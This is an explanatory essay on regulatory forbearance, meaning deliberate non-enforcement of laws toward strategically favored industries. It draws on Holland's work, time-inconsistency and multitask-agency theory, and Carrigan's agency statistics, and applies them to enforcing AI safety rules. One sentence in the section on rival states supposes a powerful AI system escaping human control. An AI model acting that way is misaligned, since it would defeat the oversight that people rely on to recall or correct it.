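# Regulatory forbearance toward strategic industries and the enforcement of AI safety rules

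## What regulatory forbearance is and how to recognize it

On February 10, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the US Attorney General to open no new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions. The act, a 1977 law that forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials, stayed in force. Trump justified the pause in the White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) by arguing that national security depends in large part on the country and its companies gaining "strategic business advantages" in areas such as critical minerals and deep-water ports.

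Regulatory forbearance is a state's deliberate and reversible decision not to apply, or not to fully enforce, a law it could enforce. Tax offices, labor inspectorates and financial authorities have practiced it. It matters for AI because governments now writing safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, often regard the companies that build them as important to national wealth and power. Older industries offer evidence on whether leniency toward strategically important companies makes later rules harder to enforce.

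The political scientist Alisha Holland developed the concept while studying street vendors and squatters in Latin American cities. In *Voting for Forbearance*, Holland (2015) defined forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law." The state must have the means to punish the offense, a political actor must choose not to, and the state must keep the right to reverse that choice, so that offenders still run a legal risk. The bribery pause meets all these conditions. Trump complained in the order that enforcement had stretched the law "to a steadily increasing degree," which suggests the government had the means to punish violations. The choice was explicit, the pause had an end date, and a closing clause denied companies any right they could enforce in court against the government.

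### Telling it apart from weakness, capture, repeal and discretion

Unenforced law is usually attributed to a lack of money and staff, but politicians may also choose not to enforce it. Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, proposed ways to distinguish the two. Holland argued that a real shortage tends to reduce enforcement against everyone alike, whereas forbearance reduces it selectively, according to political interest. In the 34 districts of Greater Santiago, Chile, Holland asked officials how many unlicensed vendors they had counted and how often they had called in the police against them. Poor districts ran fewer operations, after accounting for the number of vendors. Their arrests for ordinary crime were not similarly low, so the police were evidently able to act. The sample was small and Holland treated the estimates with caution, but they were consistent with the officials' views. Officials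 in poor districts thought a mayor would lose support by enforcing the law, while those in better-off districts thought a mayor would gain it.

A more precise test follows cases from one office to the next to find the step at which they stop. *Enforcement Process Tracing* (Bozçağa and Holland, 2018) developed this test for squatters in Colombia and building permits in Turkey. In Holland's records from Lima, Peru, for example, the authorities carried out 212 evictions through legal channels, on land that belonged to the Ministry of Defense, a mining concession and a city market, but evictions that needed a local mayor's cooperation almost never went ahead. For a large company, the equivalent is to check whether inspectors found the breach and lawyers prepared a case before someone more senior stopped it.

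Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021) point out in *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement* that incapacity is structural and should stay roughly constant, so a sharp change in enforcement under an unchanged law suggests that willingness to enforce has changed. None of these tests is foolproof. As Holland acknowledged, a government can withdraw an agency's resources to stop it from enforcing the law. An inspectorate without staff may therefore be the result of forbearance, and it matters who removed the staff and whether neighboring offices kept theirs.

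Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees, regardless of what the government intended. From the outside, it can look like forbearance. In US coal mining, new safety laws have generally followed accidents that made the news. According to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, critics of the Mine Safety and Health Administration see this pattern as evidence that the industry dominates its regulator between disasters. Gordon and Hafer (2013), in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, drew attention to the politicians who oversee the regulator. When those politicians leave office or change their goals, the regulator's conduct should change too. If a new minister orders an end to leniency and the regulator complies, the leniency was probably forbearance, but if the regulator stays lenient despite the order, that suggests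 capture. The test fails if the industry has also won over the politicians.

Repeal, amnesty and pardon differ from forbearance because the state gives up its right to punish. In 2012 President Barack Obama suspended the deportation of young people who had entered the United States illegally as children. Holland counted this formal policy as forbearance because the next president could reverse it and the people it protected remained legally insecure. The test is whether a government could resume punishment by issuing an instruction or would have to pass a law. Holland also distinguished forbearance from prolonged neglect, after which a state cannot easily reverse course, and noted that politicians keep their leverage only by maintaining the information and procedures that enforcement requires. An agency that stops inspecting an industry for long enough may therefore lose the ability to resume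 enforcement without realizing it.

Forbearance also differs from the ordinary discretion of prosecutors and inspectors. No authority punishes every offense, and Dewey and colleagues treat full enforcement as the exception. Prosecutors drop weak cases, save their staff for serious ones and are lenient with offenders who supply information. Forbearance begins when someone with political responsibility decides how to treat a whole class of offenders or offenses before looking at the facts of any one case. The bribery order reversed ordinary discretion by making leniency the default and requiring the Attorney General's special permission for a new prosecution.

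### The forms it takes

Governments can be lenient with or without paperwork. The main forms, from the least formal to the most, are these:

| Form | What the government does | What it takes to resume enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Unenforced violations | Officials know of breaches and leave them alone, often with no written decision | A new instruction |
| Dropped cases and waived penalties | Officials open a case, then close it or forgo the fine | New cases, usually over new breaches |
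| Grace periods and postponed dates | The rule is in force without penalties, or the duty itself starts later | Nothing, if the date holds |
| Statutory power to waive duties | An agency switches off part of a statute for a class of firms | A new rulemaking |
| Safe harbors | The legislature shields firms from liability, sometimes on stated conditions | Usually a new statute |

More formal leniency is usually easier for outsiders to see and harder for the government to withdraw. Grace periods are the exception, because full enforcement can begin when they expire unless someone extends them.

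*Administrative Forbearance*, a 2016 law review article by Deacon, uses the term for a power Congress grants an agency to deprive parts of a statute of legal force. The leading example is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications. In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband providers such as Comcast and Verizon as common carriers, which automatically placed them under a long list of statutory duties, and in the same decision it lifted many of those duties. Unlike an ordinary waiver, which excuses one company because of its particular circumstances, administrative forbearance removes a requirement for everyone, or for an entire category of firms, until the agency restores it.

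Holland and Deacon use one word for different acts. A street vendor whom the police ignore is still breaking the law, but a broadband provider that the FCC has released from a duty no longer has to meet it. Deacon, who had represented telecommunications carriers in some of the proceedings the article covers, thought the formal version clearly better than quiet non-enforcement because the agency acts in the open, the public can comment, and opponents can go straight to court. Deacon also thought it could be used against capture, since Congress can set strict duties as the starting point and make the agency justify each departure. Critics fear favoritism. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, whom Deacon quotes, called a broad executive power to nullify statutory requirements a "particularly dangerous form of government power." Its constitutionality is also in doubt, because the Supreme Court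 in 1998 struck down a law that let the president cancel individual spending items and tax benefits after signing them.

Regulators can also create safe harbors without legislation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm which followed official guidance will only have to correct any failure for the future. The firm must still achieve the result the rule requires, but it has little punishment to fear.

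Safe harbors, fast-track drug approval and dual mandates resemble forbearance but are not pure cases of it. A company inside a statutory safe harbor faces no liability for the government to overlook. Under fast-track approval, the regulator openly applies an easier or quicker route to market that the law provides, and forbearance occurs only if it then fails to hold the company to the conditions attached to that route. A dual mandate is a legal duty on one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. It may give officials a standing reason to be lenient without anyone deciding that they should be. All of these can show what happens to safety rules when a state has favored an industry, but the evidence applies to forbearance itself only by analogy.

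### What makes an industry strategic

Politicians use the word "strategic" loosely. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to give it content with a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is how far its benefits or risks extend beyond the firms and military bodies that handle it, which would therefore give it too little attention on their own. Nationalization is how much those effects favor one country over its rivals. Because the three terms are multiplied, a low score on any one makes the total low. Armies need machine guns, but these score low on externality because existing suppliers readily provide them. Fundamental medical research has large spillovers, but it scores low on nationalization because rival countries soon share them. Aircraft engines score high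 because steep learning curves keep newcomers out. Nitrates scored high in the First World War because Germany needed Chilean nitrates for explosives and a British blockade could cut off the supply.

Ding and Dafoe were advising on which assets deserve to be called strategic. For the study of forbearance, the government's own belief matters, whether or not it is correct. A strategic industry here is one that a government favors because it considers the industry vital to national security, growth or technological rank.

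That belief changes the motive for leniency. The mayors Holland describes held back to win votes and help the poor, whereas a government that goes easy on a strategic industry sees enforcement as a handicap in competition with other countries. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the bribery order, *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025), made this argument under the heading "American security requires American economic strength." The same reasoning appears when less is at stake. Dewey and colleagues cite research finding that Latin American agencies left labor rules unenforced as trade opening exposed firms to foreign competition, and that Bavarian politicians, competing with other German states over tax, cut inspections of small and medium-sized businesses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of giving up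 AI rules for the sake of an international race, calls the pattern "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds that it existed well before AI. Leniency with this motive may also last longer, because international rivalry seldom ends, while a mayor may resume enforcement after an election.

Holland's definition of forbearance applies to large firms as well as street vendors because it doesn't specify who benefits. Holland told Princeton Alumni Weekly that governments often decline to enforce laws the rich tend to break, such as tax laws, and the 2015 paper uses the term "regressive forbearance" for leniency that mainly benefits the well-off. Tax Notes (2022) reported that R. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone extended the idea to explain why the European Commission had grown reluctant to bring infringement proceedings, its legal actions against member states that break EU law.

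The electoral theory of forbearance applies poorly to large companies. Holland (2017), in *Forbearance as Redistribution*, presented leniency as an informal welfare policy, and voters understood it as one. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 percent of poor respondents thought a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25 percent for a candidate who planned to enforce it. Holland expected both poor and better-off voters to reject leniency toward offenses that mainly benefit the rich. If that is right, a government that is lenient toward large companies needs some other public justification, and national security is an obvious one.

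Large companies also have more power over politicians than street vendors do. A vendor depends on politicians who can revoke their leniency, and each vendor has only a modest amount at stake. Vendors in Lima value selling on a central street at about $1,560 a year, according to Good Authority. A large company can hire lawyers, lobby to make the leniency permanent, or threaten to leave, as OpenAI's chief executive did in 2023 over the European Union's planned AI rules. Holland's methods are also harder to apply to strategic industries. Holland could compare dozens of districts and thousands of offenders, but a strategic industry may have only a handful of firms, too few to distinguish a lopsided pattern from chance.

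### Enforcement credibility and how to see damage to it

Enforcement credibility is how far firms believe that breaking a rule will be punished. Dewey and colleagues trace the idea to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an order counted as law only if there was a probability that officials would use coercion to uphold it. Forbearance lowers that probability for as long as it lasts, more or less by definition. To damage credibility, it must also make firms keep doubting the threat of punishment after the government wants them to believe it again, or make them doubt threats attached to other rules. Mining Technology quoted a report on American mines in which Cohen feared that operators who had chronically disregarded safety would learn that they could escape the heaviest sanctions "by the grace of a friendly administration." This prediction about what other mine operators will conclude needs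 testing.

A rise in violations after the leniency ends would be the most direct evidence, but official counts are unreliable. Enforcement agencies produce much of the data, and an agency that stops inspecting records fewer violations. A useful measure has to come from another source. Holland counted new squatter homes in Bogotá using the water company's records of first-time provisional connections, which did not depend on inspectors noticing the houses. The records showed 23,024 such connections between 2006 and 2011. Accident and injury figures can serve a similar purpose for safety rules if firms cannot easily hide them.

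Weaker penalties and missed deadlines are easier to find. If a regulator that once held back from enforcement later settles for smaller fines than it imposes elsewhere for similar breaches, or lets a firm miss the deadline for a required safety study, the earlier leniency may have contributed. The same political pressure may equally have produced both. It helps to compare favored and unfavored firms under the same law, or periods before and after the government's attitude changed while the law did not.

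Firms' stated expectations are the most direct evidence of credibility, because credibility is a belief. After the bribery order, the law firm Davis Polk said that American companies would probably receive substantially more favorable treatment. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, suggested that companies already under monitors or compliance duties from earlier settlements might consider revisiting those terms with the Justice Department. Expectations of leniency had thus begun to extend from future cases to obligations that companies had already accepted. The same article advised companies to watch how the guidance developed before making significant changes to their anti-bribery programs, so at that point lawyers' expectations had shifted but companies' behavior had not yet changed.

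## Theory: why leniency now may weaken enforcement later

A company deciding whether to obey a safety rule can weigh the cost of obeying against the likely cost of getting caught. In the simplest economic model of deterrence, it complies when

q × p × F ≥ c

Here c is the cost of complying, F is the fine, p is the chance that the regulator detects a breach, and q is the chance that the state punishes a detected breach. Enforcement credibility is firms' estimate of q. A firm can look up the fine and estimate the chance of detection from the number of inspectors, but q depends on what officials will want to do. Firms have to infer it from what officials have done before and from what the state would lose by punishing a breach.

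The model leaves out a good deal, including private lawsuits, customers' reactions and the scruples of a firm's own staff, all of which keep some companies compliant when q is low. It is still useful for working out how leniency toward one breach might affect the next.

### What firms learn from an unpunished breach

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that compliance costs $40 million, the regulator detects half of all breaches, and the fine is $200 million. Firms then comply only if they put q at 0.4 or more. They don't know what kind of state they face. They give a probability of 0.6 to a "tough" state, which punishes 90 percent of detected breaches, and 0.4 to a "promoter," which punishes 20 percent. Their initial estimate of q is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and they comply. As they watch how the state treats detected breaches, they revise the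 estimate by Bayes' rule:

| What firms have seen | Their estimate of q | Do they comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.62 | Yes |
| One unpunished breach | 0.31 | No |
| One unpunished, then one punished | 0.52 | Yes |
| Two unpunished | 0.22 | No |
| Two unpunished, then one punished | 0.27 | No |
| Two unpunished, then two punished | 0.43 | Yes |

Firms start with odds of 1.5 to 1 that the state is tough. A tough state leaves a detected breach unpunished 10 percent of the time and a promoter does so 80 percent of the time, so each unpunished breach divides the odds by eight. Each punishment multiplies them by only 4.5. A single lapse is therefore easy to repair, but a short run of lapses takes a longer run of punishments to undo. The government could instead restore compliance at once by raising the fine to about $258 million after one unpunished breach, or about $370 million after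 two.

Leniency does more damage than punishment repairs here because of the rates chosen. If the tough state punished 80 percent of breaches and the promoter 10 percent, one punishment would more than make up for one lapse. The effect of each event depends on how surprising it would be from a state that meant to enforce its rules. A tough state might well grant a published grace period after passing a complicated law. If firms think either kind of state would have granted it, they learn nothing from it and q stays at 0.62. They learn more if the government extends the period without a good reason when it is due to end.

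The effect of leniency also depends on how visible it is. When an official quietly drops a case, the firm concerned and its lawyers may be the only ones who find out. A public order not to enforce a law reaches every firm at once, including firms subject to other rules, though it also gives the government a chance to explain its decision.

### Why a government may not want to punish later

Economists have long had reason to doubt that a tough state will always stay tough, as it does in the example. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a well-meaning government can make a promise that is sensible at the time and later find it sensible to break. They called such plans inconsistent, and economists now call the problem time inconsistency.

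One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, and people would stay away if they were sure the government would never pay for dams and levees. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. Refusing to help would have been the better policy if people had believed it, but the refusal was never credible.

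Kydland and Prescott set this out with two periods. The government chooses a policy in each, π₁ and π₂, and private actors make decisions x₁ and x₂. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how those decisions respond to policy, and everyone agrees on the social goal, S. In the second period x₁ is already in the past, so a government doing its best from that point chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

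The best plan as seen from the start satisfies a longer condition:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The additional term reflects how the expected policy affected people's earlier decisions. On the flood plain, it is the value of discouraging people from building. By the second period people have already decided whether to build, so the government no longer has a reason to count that value. The two conditions are the same only if expectations didn't affect the earlier decisions, or if those decisions made no difference to the goal.

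The problem arises even though the government in the model considers the whole future at every step. *Rules vs. Discretion After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) points out that it also arises in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on conflicting interests.

A government that goes easy on a strategic industry while it grows may struggle to keep a promise to be strict once it matures. By then the industry employs more people, supplies the armed forces and supports the stock market, so the harm to the state from punishing it may outweigh the gain in safety. Firms that foresee this have reason to put off spending on safety and to grow in ways that make punishment more harmful to the state.

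Time inconsistency undermines the recovery in the worked example. Suppose the industry's growth lowers the tough state's rate of punishment from 90 to 35 percent. Even firms that are certain they face a tough state now put q at 0.35, below the 0.4 needed for them to comply, so no record of past punishments can restore compliance. Each punishment is also weaker evidence, since it multiplies the odds that the state is tough by 1.75 instead of 4.5. The government might try a smaller fine that it is willing to impose, but a fine below $80 million would not deter firms even if every detected breach were punished, because half of all breaches go undetected.

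Banking offers the closest worked-out parallel. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks, each of which lends to one of two industries. If one bank fails, the regulator lets the other buy it. If both fail, no healthy bank is left to buy them, and selling their assets to less skilled outsiders may lose more value than a rescue costs, in which case the regulator rescues them. Because the banks know this, they lend to the same industry so that they will fail together, and joint failures become more common. The regulator would do better to rule out rescues in advance, but the banks wouldn't believe it because a rescue would still be the better option once both had failed.

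The equivalent for safety rules would be "too many to punish." Suspending the only firm that skipped a test would just send its customers to competitors, but suspending every large firm for skipping it would shut down the industry. Firms would therefore have a reason to take the same shortcuts. Acharya and Yorulmazer extended the model to one big and one small bank and found that the small bank has the stronger reason to follow the other. They cite research showing that US regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84.

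The parallel with banks is imperfect because a regulator either closes a bank or keeps it open, but can set a fine at almost any level. Time inconsistency should therefore weaken fines less than license withdrawals, recalls and orders to stop production. Acharya and Yorulmazer also found that a regulator can remove banks' incentive to fail together by taking a large enough share from the owners of the banks it rescues, unless this leaves the owners with so small a stake that they start choosing bad projects. A safety regulator might likewise penalize shareholders while leaving the factory running.

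Governments do sometimes keep promises of this kind, as they do with patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain by canceling its patent and letting everyone copy it. Kydland and Prescott, who used this as their second example, remarked that few people would seriously consider doing so. Governments honor patents because a rule fixes their length in advance. Such a rule can be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a flat ban on flood relief from a rule that specifies in advance how the government will respond to different circumstances. A promise to be strict later may therefore survive if a law specifies when leniency ends and what happens next. By contrast, US bank supervisors who kept insolvent savings-and-loan associations open in the 1980s had wide freedom to decide case by case.

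### Agencies with two jobs

A regulator may also drift toward leniency without any decision from above. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things, only some of which are easy to measure. They illustrated this with the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Such pay may get teachers to work harder, but critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

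In their model a worker divides a limited amount of attention among tasks, and the employer pays according to imperfect measurements of the results. For a single task, the total gain to both sides is

benefit − cost of effort − ½ · r · α² · σ²

where α is the rate of reward, σ² is the amount of random error in the measurement, and r is the worker's dislike of risk. The last term is the price of paying people for luck. It grows with the error, so it makes little sense to offer large rewards for a task that is hard to measure. But if the employer rewards only the other task, attention shifts toward it. The best contract may therefore be a fixed wage with no reward for either. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should sort tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure, so that one worker handles the measurable tasks and another the rest.

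Legislators rarely have the self-restraint of the employer in this model. They can count new licenses, flights and investments and praise an agency for them, but they can't observe the accidents it prevented. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the theory to US government agencies and concluded that they will systematically neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it conflicts with one that is easy to measure. The conflict is essential because an agency would do more safety work if that work also helped it promote its industry. Biber's examples include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must screen out unsafe drugs but also approve good ones quickly, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to encourage both civil aviation and its safety.

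This drift can occur without regulatory capture or lazy staff. Even officials who share the legislature's aims can drift if the legislature can't be sure that they share them and so judges them by results. The drift can also work against industry. Injuries from an approved drug can be easier to count than the patients who would have benefited from an earlier approval, so an agency judged mainly by those injuries may become too cautious. The theory predicts neglect of whichever goal is harder to measure, so anyone applying it to a safety agency must first establish which goal that is. The public-policy scholar Christopher Carrigan has since tested the idea on US agencies.

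Officials also think about their careers. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole argued in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1998) that officials work less hard when their agency pursues several missions, especially "fuzzy" ones, where outsiders are unsure which mission it is pursuing. If so, a dual mandate should weaken both industry promotion and safety, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that one should gain at the other's expense.

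A safety rule that arrives late may fall to an agency unprepared to enforce it. Biber thinks that agencies often fail to correct their neglect of a goal, even though they could invest in better ways to measure it. He attributes this to their history and the professional outlook of the people they recruit. An agency that has spent years helping an industry grow will probably have hired people who are good at that. Legislators can split the agency, but Biber thinks this is often impractical when its goals are closely connected. They can also have a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or let it veto them. A veto protects the neglected goal better, but leads to more litigation and delay.

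### When past leniency binds the government in court

In the United States, a firm that has relied on leniency will usually lose if it argues that punishing it now would be unfair. Zachary Price's *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (2017) examines when the constitutional guarantee of due process protects people who acted on official assurances that a federal law would not apply to them. Courts have generally refused protection when officials promised only not to prosecute, even when the result was harsh, but have sometimes granted it when officials said the conduct was lawful.

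Price bases the distinction on the separation of powers. Officials may decide which past violations to pursue, but they may not license future ones, because only Congress can change the law. English monarchs once claimed the power to suspend statutes, and the US Constitution denies presidents that power by requiring them to execute the laws faithfully. If a promise of leniency bound the courts, any president could in effect repeal a statute by persuading enough people to break it.

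The Justice Department under Obama told prosecutors that they should generally leave alone marijuana businesses that complied with state law. Selling the drug remained a federal crime, and the guidance guaranteed nothing, so people who opened shops risked long sentences if a later government reversed the policy. Price gives the existing doctrine an "uneasy defense" but proposes wider protection for people who gave the government information because of a promise of leniency, and for firms that supplied services to a business that officials were openly tolerating. Price also suggests that a very long period of open non-enforcement should eventually count as a defense. Courts have not generally adopted these proposals.

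In the United States, firms' legal reliance on past leniency is therefore a weak reason to expect that leniency to prevent later enforcement, at least when officials choose their words carefully. The government can change course after issuing a statement of enforcement priorities, but it may not be able to after issuing guidance that interprets the law as permitting a practice. Firms have good reason to press for such guidance, and a regulator that grants it may give up more enforcement power than it intended.

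### The case for waiting

Leniency may also be justified, because governments often know little about a new technology and a mistaken rule can do lasting harm. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organization, made this argument to the White House science office in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* (2025). It recommended "strategic forbearance" toward AI, in which regulators would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gathered evidence, and would hold off on new AI-specific rules.

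The argument rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The center cites a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that making an irreversible decision at once, when its effects are uncertain, gives up the chance to learn first. Suppose, for example, that a rule would cost $100 million and be hard to repeal. The technology is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and if it is dangerous, the rule prevents $240 million of harm. Adopting the rule now has an expected value of 0.5 × 240 − 100 = $20 million. Suppose also that waiting a few years reveals whether the technology is dangerous, but lets $60 million of the harm occur if it is. The government then adopts the rule only if it is needed, and the expected value is 0.5 × (180 − 100) = $40 million, twice that of adopting the rule now.

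Bad rules do tend to stay, because no process removes them the way customers abandon a bad product. Federal standards for cars still required a foot-operated brake when General Motors sought an exemption for a self-driving model in January 2018. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the safety agency took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020 before any final decision. The center prefers the precedent of a 2004 law that delayed rules on passenger safety aboard private spacecraft until there were enough flights to learn from.

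Waiting to pass a rule might even protect a government's credibility as an enforcer, because it cannot break a promise to enforce a rule that does not exist yet. If it passes the rule before it knows enough to apply it, officials may have to overlook many breaches, and firms will learn from each one that breaches can go unpunished.

The center also cites two legal scholars, but their remarks support its position less than it suggests. Richard Posner warned in 2001 that enforcement agencies and courts lacked the technical resources and speed to deal with a complex, rapidly changing business sector. That is a reason for modesty about new rules, but also a reason to doubt the center's alternative, since the same institutions would have to apply existing laws to AI. Cass Sunstein wrote about regulators who cannot attach probabilities to the outcomes they imagine. His article, "Maximin," is named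 after the principle of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which may favor early rules for a dangerous technology.

The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to keep enforcing existing laws, so its recommendation is also not forbearance in Holland's sense. Its argument therefore does not support leaving existing safety duties unenforced, and inspections and investigations under those duties are one way to gather the evidence it wants. Some of its proposals, however, would make later correction harder. For example, it asks Congress to bar states from regulating how companies design and train AI models. This would end state experiments that might produce evidence, and undoing the bar would take another act of Congress.

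The option-value argument is weakest where it rests on the assumption that the government can still act effectively after waiting. In the illustration, waiting was worth $40 million because the later rule worked as well as an early one. If leniency makes the later rule less than about 78 percent as effective, waiting is worth less than the $20 million from acting at once. The case for forbearance therefore depends on whether the other mechanisms are strong in practice.

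### When rival states loosen rules together

International rivalry may prevent the waiting period from ending. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes a cycle in which rival states each relax their AI rules for fear that the other will pull ahead. They intend to regulate eventually, but only after they have won. Abiri compares this cycle to the security dilemma in international relations, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself alarm others, whose response leaves everyone less safe.

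Abiri identifies three assumptions behind that plan: that a burst of speed will produce a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that the security gained by arriving first outweighs the dangers of hasty deployment. Abiri disputes all three and gives the most concrete evidence against the first. In a public ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If leads shrink that quickly, the government may never have one secure enough to start regulating. The promise to regulate after winning is also time-inconsistent, because a government with a narrow lead will still have as much to lose by slowing its companies down as it did before.

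Abiri also uses the irreversibility argument to support regulation. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favors delaying whichever step cannot be undone, which the International Center for Law & Economics takes to be regulation. Abiri argues that deploying a powerful AI system should wait instead, because nobody could recall, repair or contain one that had escaped human control. Regulation can also produce information, since required tests and staged releases would show how systems fail. Abiri cites the rules that biologists agreed on at Asilomar, California, in 1975, under which genetic research continued with different levels of containment for different risks.

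The evidence for the cycle itself is weaker. Abiri quotes many American officials and executives who oppose regulation by pointing to China. The main Chinese example is the July 2023 rules for generative AI, from which Beijing removed a draft requirement that companies obtain a license in advance. But the final rules kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls. Abiri acknowledges that Chinese policymaking is opaque and that the evidence about it is circumstantial. Both countries may have loosened their rules for domestic reasons. To show that they were responding to each other, one would need evidence that officials in one country loosened rules because the other had already done so.

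If Abiri is right that well-designed rules cost companies little, forbearance would weaken deterrence less. In the worked example, if compliance cost $10 million instead of $40 million, firms would comply with q as low as 0.1, so even the promoter's 20 percent would be enough. A government would also have less to gain from forbearance.

### Predictions to check against the record

Several of these theories predict weak enforcement after a period of leniency, so finding it would not show which of them is right. They differ in their more detailed predictions:

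| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Violations rise after firms see breaches go unpunished, and fall again after repeated punishment | Compliance holds steady through open, unexplained leniency |
| Time inconsistency | Penalties weaken as the industry becomes more valuable to the state, especially penalties that stop production | Regulators suspend the most important firms as readily as minor ones |
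| Multitask agencies | Agencies with two jobs neglect the goal that is harder to measure | Combined agencies enforce as well as separate ones in similar industries |
| Legal reliance | Courts protect firms that officials told their conduct was lawful, but not firms that officials merely promised to leave alone | Firms regularly defeat new enforcement by citing past inaction |
| Option value | The waiting period ends on time, with better rules that firms obey | Governments keep extending it, or learn little from it |
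| Rivalry | States loosen rules in response to rivals and postpone the return to enforcement | States tighten their rules while rivals loosen theirs |

A change of government can help show whether weak compliance comes from doubts about the government's resolve or from time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott noted that a new administration with different priorities immediately changes what people expect. A stricter successor may therefore restore compliance fairly quickly if doubts about the old government's resolve were the problem. If the industry has become too valuable to punish, the successor faces the same problem and will probably soon start making exceptions.

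Accidents make safety failures easy to measure for a while, so the multitask theory predicts that an agency with two jobs will enforce more strictly after one and then relax as attention fades. But a serious accident also raises the value of safety to the government, which could make punishment worthwhile even for a strategic industry. A better test is to compare how strictly the rules are enforced before and after legislators move safety enforcement to a separate agency, while the industry remains just as important to the state. If enforcement improves, the combined mandate was probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, the cause more likely lies with the government that both agencies answer to.

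## Statistical comparisons of agencies, bank supervisors and favored firms

In *Structured to Fail*, Carrigan (2012) compared 144 US federal agencies and found that those combining regulation with other work tend to fall further short of their goals than other agencies. Earlier writers had mostly relied on individual failures.

The data came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used between 2002 and 2008 to score nearly every federal program. Budget examiners set the scores with input from the agencies. Carrigan used the part of each score that measured, from 0 to 100, how far a program had met its goals. Carrigan then averaged the results of 1,062 programs by agency, giving more weight to programs with more money. An agency counted as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.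 Carrigan also used a government survey that asked employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

| Type of agency | Number | Mean score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

By these averages, mixed agencies score 24 percent below pure regulators and 15 percent below agencies that do not regulate. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book mistakenly says that mixed agencies score "32% lower" than other regulators, but 32 percent is how much higher pure regulators score than mixed agencies.

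After controlling for each agency's funding and political leaning, Carrigan still finds that mixed agencies score 9.5 points lower than the rest. Comparing only agencies within the same department gives the same estimate. Closing the gap would raise the average mixed agency's score by about a fifth.

The most relevant comparison for deciding whether to split a regulator is between the mixed agencies and the 11 pure regulators. The pure regulators score about 15 points higher, but because there are so few of them and scores vary widely within each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 30 points. Carrigan's estimate of 9.5 points is more precise because it compares mixed agencies with all 106 others, but 95 of those do not regulate.

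The scores are also open to doubt because the executive branch was rating its own programs. Under the Bush administration, agencies that outside experts considered conservative scored higher. A conservative shift as large as the gap between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with about 11 more points, which is larger than the estimated effect of mixing. Carrigan's regressions control for political leaning, but only as well as the experts' rankings measure it.

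### Which side of a mixed agency suffers

In Carrigan's figures for the 38 mixed agencies, regulatory programs averaged 49.0 and other programs 48.2. Agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did neither better nor worse overall. These results do not support what critics of mixed agencies usually assume, that regulation loses out to the agency's other work.

This result fits the multitask theory poorly and fits better with the argument of Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, which implies that both missions suffer. However, the scores measure success against goals that each agency set with the budget office. An agency that had given up on some hard-to-measure part of safety and left it out of its goals could still have scored well.

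Having several kinds of work doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. Carrigan repeated the comparison for agencies that combined other types of program with something else, and five of the six types showed no statistically clear effect. The exception was programs in which federal employees provide a service directly. Combining those with other work was associated with a loss of about 11 points.

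Confusion among staff explains only a little of the gap. Employees of mixed agencies were slightly less likely to know how their work related to the agency's goals, but allowing for this reduces the gap from 9.5 to 8.2 points. When Carrigan compares agencies within the same department, allowing for it makes almost no difference.

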